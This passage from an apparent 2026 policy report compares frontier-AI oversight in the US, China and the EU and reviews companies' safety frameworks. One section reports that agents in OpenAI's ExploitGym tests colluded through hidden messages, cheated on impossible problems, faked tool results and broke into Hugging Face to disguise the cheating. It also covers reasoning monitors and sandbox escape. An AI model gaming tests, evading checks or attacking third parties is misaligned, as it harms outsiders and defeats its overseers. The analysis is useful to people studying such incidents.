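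Some of the officials' complaints were more about Anthropic's attitude than its software. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Regulators need to trust the companies they oversee, as California's dealings with Cruise showed, but the administration's main complaint was that Anthropic disagreed about the danger, not that it had hidden it. Punishing disagreement will make companies more obedient, but it won't necessarily make their models safer.

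Accounts of the government's role before the release differ. A person close to the company told the reporters quoted in Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. A source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government had received several notices of the launch and did not object. Either way, the government allowed the release and acted three days later on what another company had found, so the best warning came from improvised post-market monitoring.

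### Delay and favoritism

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Order backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until general access | About 18 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |
| Reported change to the system | New classifier | None |

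The delays were short compared with those in drug or medical device review. But if a model lasts only 10 to 15 months, as critics of an "FDA for AI" estimate, 18 days is about 4% to 6% of its life and 13 days is about 3% to 4%. A 30-day review would take 7% to 10%, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have taken 20% to 30%. A company can lose less time by starting the review while it finishes other work, if it knows in advance that the government will want one.

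The Fable 5 shutdown was more disruptive than these figures suggest because it removed a product people were already using. Customers who have built software around a model can plan for a late launch, but not for losing the model at 10 p.m. on a Friday.

The delay to GPT-5.6 could have prevented attacks, even though nobody changed the model, if the 20 companies with early access used those 13 days to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The government could support this argument by publishing how many flaws they repaired. OpenAI's objection also applies, since every defender outside the 20 had to wait.

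The charge of favoritism rests mainly on the first two weeks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the administration in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted that some people suspected a connection to the dispute. Sacks denied any connection. Digital Today, citing The Information, reported that the day after the directive, the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies.

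An administration official gave Axios a more innocent explanation, that no other model passed the bar set by Mythos. This is consistent with the government stepping in again when OpenAI had a powerful new model ready. It is harder to reconcile with the jailbreak being the reason for the directive, if GPT-5.5 could do everything the jailbreak had revealed.

The government's treatment of OpenAI makes a simple vendetta against Anthropic less likely, but it does not show that officials applied the same standard to both companies. OpenAI may have fared better because its model was less dangerous, because it cooperated sooner, or because officials liked it more. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

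### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. It showed the text to a group of companies at the White House on August 4 but declined to publish it. The watchdog group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

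On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, partly under the exemption for classified information. In August, however, a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration was still refusing to release the text in early November.

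The framework's contents are known only through people who attended the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models (those users can reach only through the developer) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a "national security risk", though it reportedly defines neither term. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Various officials run the review, rather than a single agency. On this description, the framework is closer to informal oversight than to a formal regime, because it leaves open who decides and on what evidence.

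Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, which would miss dangers that arise earlier. In a breach that became public over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which ran partly on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' September article *Scoop* (2026). Limits on employees' access may reduce the risk during the 30 days, but the company may already have been using an unreleased model internally for months.

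Reports differ on who attended the meeting. Fortune (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be true if a few small companies attended and most did not. Axios adds that companies had marked up a draft, but those at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final version, so even the best-informed companies are working partly from memory.

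This gives large companies an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than critics fear. The framework's burdens fall on developers of the most capable closed models, and a startup with a weaker model can ignore it. A smaller company that approaches the frontier is at a disadvantage because it may not know whether its model is covered, while its established rivals know roughly what reviewers want and which officials to call. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Customers may also come to prefer models that seem to have government approval. So far, no resulting loss of sales has been documented.

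Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reports a provision that nothing in the framework should restrict these models after release. This spares their developers a review but weakens the case for the whole scheme. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so review before release is most valuable for open models, if they are dangerous enough to need it.

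The exemption also leaves Chinese developers out of the framework, though their open models are close behind the American frontier. They would have little reason to volunteer anyway. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, but an American rule alone would not keep Chinese models off the internet.

### Whether Congress should write the rules

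Critics from opposite ends of American politics describe the arrangement in almost the same words. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but he considers the current system worse in some respects than an approval process openly created by Congress would be. An agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons, hear objections and stay within limits set by Congress. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and there was no published standard for what would make Fable 5 safe enough to return.

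The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, identifies a similar problem but proposes a different solution. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Its main concern is that a president could abuse the power, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or by holding back one company's model while letting a rival company in which his family had invested release its own. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out.

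Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, and wants the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. This position has obvious commercial appeal for a company that had just lost its best product while its rivals kept theirs. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that favor it. But Anthropic held the same position in its June 12 statement, when the government had just used such a power against it, so self-interest alone explains the position less fully.

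The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, opposes any pre-approval, arguing that it slows progress without adding safety. The Fable 5 case fits this view fairly well, if Anthropic's tests are right. It is weaker evidence against pre-approval in general, because the government did not block Fable 5 before release and, when it did act, had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was.

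California banned Waymo from freeways within a week of the incidents, under published rules. This suggests that a statute would not have been too slow, which defenders of the June directive could argue it would have been. The ban was also much narrower than Lutnick's directive. Export law let Lutnick restrict users by nationality, which had little to do with the fault, and as a result Americans lost access too. A purpose-built law could have let officials order Anthropic to block security-related requests for a few weeks while people kept using Fable 5 for everything else.

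Such a law would not require the government to reveal hacking methods. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. Defining failure would be harder. A car driving into a construction zone is an obvious failure, but Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the same jailbreak was dangerous at all.

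## Rules for general-purpose AI in the European Union and China

The United States keeps its framework for reviewing frontier models secret, while China and the European Union (EU) publish their rules. China requires a company to test a chatbot and register it with the government before the public can use it. The EU lets a company release a general-purpose model without official approval, but requires it to assess and reduce the model's risks and can penalize the company after release.

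### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require registration for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The application includes the company's assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labeling training data. The provincial office checks the application and passes it to the national regulator for a decision. An app built on a model that someone else has registered needs only a simpler local registration.

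The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Local offices had registered another 105 apps. Registration can be slow. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) quotes an employee of an AI company that failed its first attempt and did not learn exactly why. The company asked its peers what they had done, adjusted its model and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

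Hundreds of registrations show that companies can pass the review. The number of applicants that had to change their products to pass would be more informative. This company changed its model, but whether the change made the model safer depends on what the test measures.

### What the Chinese test measures

The pass marks are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction says it supports registration.

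| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
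| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medical information. If a tester asks for a job advertisement that excludes women and the model writes one, the answer fails. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than this suggests.

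With 1,000 questions, the test measures a model's average rate of acceptable answers fairly precisely. A model with a true rate of 88% would pass only about 3% of the time. But the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and only 20 on each of the others. The seven risks to other people's rights could therefore make up 140 of 2,000 questions, or about 70 in a sample of 1,000, and a model that failed all 70 could still score 93%.

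The test gives political content considerable weight. Three of the eight risks under socialist core values are plainly political: incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national interest or image, and separatism or threats to social stability. Most of the others, such as terrorism and pornography, would also appear in many Western companies' rules. A draft companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, similarly defines safety to include both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule, according to an introduction by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates Chinese policy documents.

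A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A limit on refusals is a good idea, whatever one thinks of the political aim, because it requires measuring how often a safeguard blocks something harmless. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests, and no published American rule limited how many.

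The list of 31 risks doesn't specifically mention hacking, biological weapons or a model acting outside human control. A tester could perhaps fail an answer containing attack code under a broader heading such as endangering national security. But testers grade only answers, so an AI agent that passes might still carry out a series of actions to break into another company's servers.

The company also has a large role in designing its own test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the final test uses similar questions, a good score may partly reflect the model's training on them. Companies must update the main question bank at least once a month, which reduces this problem. The standard's drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which know the technology well and have an interest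 in requirements they can meet. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given China's fierce competition and rapid release of new models.

There seems to be no published study that compares services before and after registration. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for download, so researchers could make a similar comparison by putting the same questions to the registered service and the downloaded model. A difference would show what the filters around the service do, though the company may also have trained the underlying model to pass the test. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that registration changes what Chinese chatbots say about politics, but much less clear that it reduces other harms.

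### Duties without a gate in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. The risks they must consider include cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

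This list of frontier risks is better than China's, but it has no equivalent of the 90% pass mark. A company largely chooses how to measure a danger and how much of it to accept. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

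The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market then have longer to comply. But the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. A Sidley Austin lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

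These powers matter because the Commission previously relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how a provider must give access to a model. It also lets a company see the Commission's file on its case and respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes any fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

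The AI Office is small for this task. Before its new powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for changes.

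### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission announced on September 1 that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, mostly about safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. Some developers received no questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

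AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during tests. Both companies disclosed the incidents in July, before the Commission could fine them. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said its first requests to advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

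Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has publicly linked a change in either company's models or testing to these inquiries. The Commission's dissatisfaction with the voluntary documents is some evidence that it needed formal powers, but the evidence would be stronger if the Commission said what the formal requests added.

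The companies may also have a good legal defense. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers who spoke to the press in October argued that this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. OpenAI's agents also ran only partly on an unreleased model, and the exclusion should not protect work with a model already on sale.

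Another possible argument is that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the Hugging Face platform was "testing in real-world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover. But the Act uses this phrase for trials of a system in its intended setting, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, so an accidental escape probably does not qualify. The Commission appears to have a reasonable case where a released model was involved, and a weaker one where the company used only a model it had never sold.

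If the defense succeeds, the Act will have a serious gap for models that developers have so far used only internally. The exclusion also fails to protect some of the people it was meant for. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub, may have to meet the same requirements as large companies. Because the exclusion depends on whether somebody has released a model and not on how dangerous it is, the Act could then cover a student's harmless model but not a frontier developer's escaped agent.

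Virkkunen said on October 9 that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This claim is hard to accept while the scope of the research exclusion is unsettled.

The inquiries are also slow compared with California's freeway ban on Waymo, which took less than a week. More than four months after the July disclosures, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Some of the delay is justified, since the Commission needs a company's internal records to learn how an agent escaped. Politics may slow the Commission further. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google about $1 billion under a different law in July. In an August Euronews article (2026), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the American administration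 might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests.

### Who checks high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI than for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

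For most of the listed uses, the provider performs this assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, states that among these uses only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently fall within the categories for outside assessors. For regulated products, existing product law often requires an approved private assessor, known as a notified body, but may let a manufacturer rely on technical standards instead. The Commission will assess systems that its AI Office supervises and that need an outside check.

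A company that sells hiring software in the EU will therefore usually review the software itself and decide whether it is good enough. The company can face penalties for doing this review badly, but no independent body has to approve the software before it is sold.

A provider can also decide that a system with one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk. New York City employers can similarly decide that the city's hiring law does not apply to them. The European rule is better designed in one respect, because the provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. New York has no list of exempt tools for inspectors to check.

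### Why the standards came late

Requirements such as "appropriate accuracy" are too vague to test directly. The EU usually solves this with harmonized standards, technical documents that turn the law's requirements into specific tests and procedures. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act.

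*Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, by Smith, who built a public tracker of this work, describes a committee with hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over who could take part and how. Large committees are slow. A more basic difficulty, which Smith notes in a separate post, was that the EU had asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. An engineer can write a standard for an electrical plug because people already know how to make a safe one. Writing one for detecting bias in a system that reads job applications is much harder when researchers still disagree about how to measure bias.

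In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft standard if the public consultation goes well, and leave the remaining comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first companies to follow a standard may have to adapt again fairly soon. The European Commission must also review each standard before the standard can give companies legal protection. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expected the first standards in 2026, when the main high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

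According to the leasing industry association Leaseurope, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that these rules start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The July law set fixed dates instead.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

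The July law came into force only six days before the first original deadline, so cautious companies had to keep preparing for August, while those that risked waiting for a delay saved money.

The postponement will also affect products sold after the new dates. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Companies have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, perhaps including some that would make the system safer. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption before long, but simple tools that work well enough could keep it for years.

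### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. Its impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The consultants who produced these figures listed the tasks the law would add, estimated how long each would take and multiplied the hours by typical wages.

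This method leaves out the cost of delay and of preparing for rules that then change. Some companies would also face a large fixed cost that the average doesn't show. The consultants estimated that a company with no quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large medical device maker already has one, but a startup selling a single hiring tool might not. The July law rightly addresses this cost by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system.

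According to the July law, late standards and late national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected, but its explanation of the delay gives no figure. No one could have measured what the rules cost in practice, because they had not yet applied.

### A repair or a sign of failure

Supporters of the postponement can argue that enforcing the rules before anyone had agreed how to meet them would have been worse. Companies would have paid lawyers to guess how to comply, authorities in different countries might have guessed differently, and small companies would have suffered most. Harmonized standards have also come late under other European laws. The July law was not a general retreat from regulation, since it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time.

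The less generous reading is that the EU wrote requirements nobody knew how to test and assumed that a committee would work out how within about two years. Extra time helps much less if the necessary science does not exist than if the committee was merely slow. The Act's general-purpose rules avoided this problem partly by relying on a code of practice that companies could sign without waiting for harmonized standards, but this left more of the measurement to the companies.

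Both explanations are probably partly right. The evidence so far suggests that the timetable can be fixed for familiar matters such as quality management, where the standards bodies had a draft ready for consultation in late 2025. It is less encouraging for bias and for accuracy in complex tasks. A useful test will be whether approved standards are available early enough in 2027 for companies to use them before December. If the EU has to postpone the same rules again for the same reason, the case that they were unworkable will be much stronger.

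## AI companies' own release rules

The EU's code of practice leaves much of the measuring to the companies, several of which had already written their own rules. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and which protections it will put in place before training or releasing a model that has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks later served as a foundation for laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

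A company knows its own models better than officials do, but it also earns money from the release it is judging.

### How a framework works

A framework starts from a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Testers might check whether a model has reached it by comparing how far novices get on a harmless version of the task with and without the model's help.

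When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, exempts only trusted users from the classifiers, and pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of model capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. The framework requires safeguards before release for "High" models, and also during development for "Critical" ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

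| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards, described in published risk reports | Safeguards before release, and during development at the Critical level | A written case that the model is safe before release, and before some large-scale internal uses |
| Who decides | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | Management, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

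None of the three gives an outsider a veto. The Decoder reported that at OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision. Management can therefore grant an exception by overruling the group.

A company can also change the rule. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but it means a rule binds the company only as long as the company wants it to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

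Still, the thresholds sometimes have consequences. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By the end of the month, it required automated monitoring whenever a model of that class used tools, even inside the company. It is unclear how much of this was due to the framework, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July, which may also have prompted the response.

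### A promise that became conditional

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced it with two sets of measures. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It will try to stay in line with these industry-wide measures if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

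Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its own commitments on models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. It recommends that the industry make such models hard to steal or misuse, even for well-funded attackers. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Security at that level should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as those it already uses against less capable attackers and will cover more kinds of request.

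Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the old promise was valuable because it would have applied when stopping was expensive. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. In a later revision, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom was never in doubt and is much weaker than a promise to pause.

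The other two companies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If each company may relax its rules when another does, one careless developer could lead all of them to do so.

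*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on how well they kept eight commitments from 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. It broke each commitment into specific actions and gave points only for what a company had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half of the available points, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores measure openness at least as much as conduct, but a promise that outsiders cannot check is a weak safeguard.

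### What OpenAI's checks missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR with a researcher from Redwood Research.

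Some of the problems were impossible, and the agents had quickly found a way to produce the answers without solving them. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could disguise the cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could examine and could redact their report. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope, so the evidence on what the checks missed comes mostly from OpenAI. Its account, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, add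 details from the company's longer technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The team's observations did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
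| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and traced the attack to its own agents the next day |

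People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble three times before the agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11. The company had the information it needed, but no clear rule about who had to be told or who could stop a test.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor. But METR's transcripts show agents reasoning quite openly that the attack was outside their task. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though the fakes were small and easy to notice.

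A stricter release rule would not have helped much, because an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Under the company's framework, a model below the Critical level needs its safeguards only before release. The model was not on sale, so there were no customers to object either, and the people at Hugging Face were third parties.

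OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the most severe kind of alert goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

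These are real corrections, but it took an accident to produce them. The warnings in May and June led to no comparable changes, but many followed within weeks once another company disclosed that it had been harmed. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures deserve some credit because they let other developers learn from the failure. Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the break-in.

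### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Because no accident prompted the delay, it is a better example of a company stopping itself than OpenAI's pause, which followed a break-in.

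The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. Even so, the delay would be less than 10% of the six weeks.

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods on smaller models, with help from the AI they already have. The big run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November, which will recover most of the lost time.

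Rivals also limit the effect of any pause. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability in June and the next company in August. If the leader waits six weeks, the world gets six more weeks to prepare, but if it waits six months, the world gets only two more months, because the second company still arrives in August. If only the second company waits, the world gains no time. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone can therefore rarely gain the world more than a few months.

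Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, much more than the six-week delay to pretraining would. The wait applies to every new model, so it slows the loop in which AI helps to build better AI.

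Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

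All these forecasts depend on one group's assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development. The group wants a much longer international slowdown. But its explanation of why the training delay achieves so little does not depend on the exact number of days.

The forecast also leaves out what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. Judging the delay will require evidence of what Anthropic changed before it started training, and whether it would otherwise have started without those changes.

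Amodei's larger hope is a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices. He says that when people turn down a rival's job offer because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, the rival almost always becomes more interested in adopting it. This would be market discipline through hiring, which is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers. It probably works better for practices that require little sacrifice than for delays that could lose a company its lead.

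Many of those researchers do not think it is enough. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow all frontier AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

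### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know about a danger first, as the team that spotted the message board in May did. They can act as a check only if they can report what they know without losing their jobs.

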